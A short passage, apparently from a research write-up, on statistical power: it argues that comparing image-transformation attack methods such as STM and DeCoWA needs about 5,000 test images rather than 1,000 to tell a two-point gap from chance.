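Both experiments would need more than the 1,000 images Wang and colleagues used. At a success rate near 70%, using 5,000 images would reduce the standard error from about 1.4 points to 0.65. A two-point difference between restyling and warping, about the size of the gap between STM and DeCoWA, could easily be chance with 1,000 images but would be fairly convincing with 5,000.
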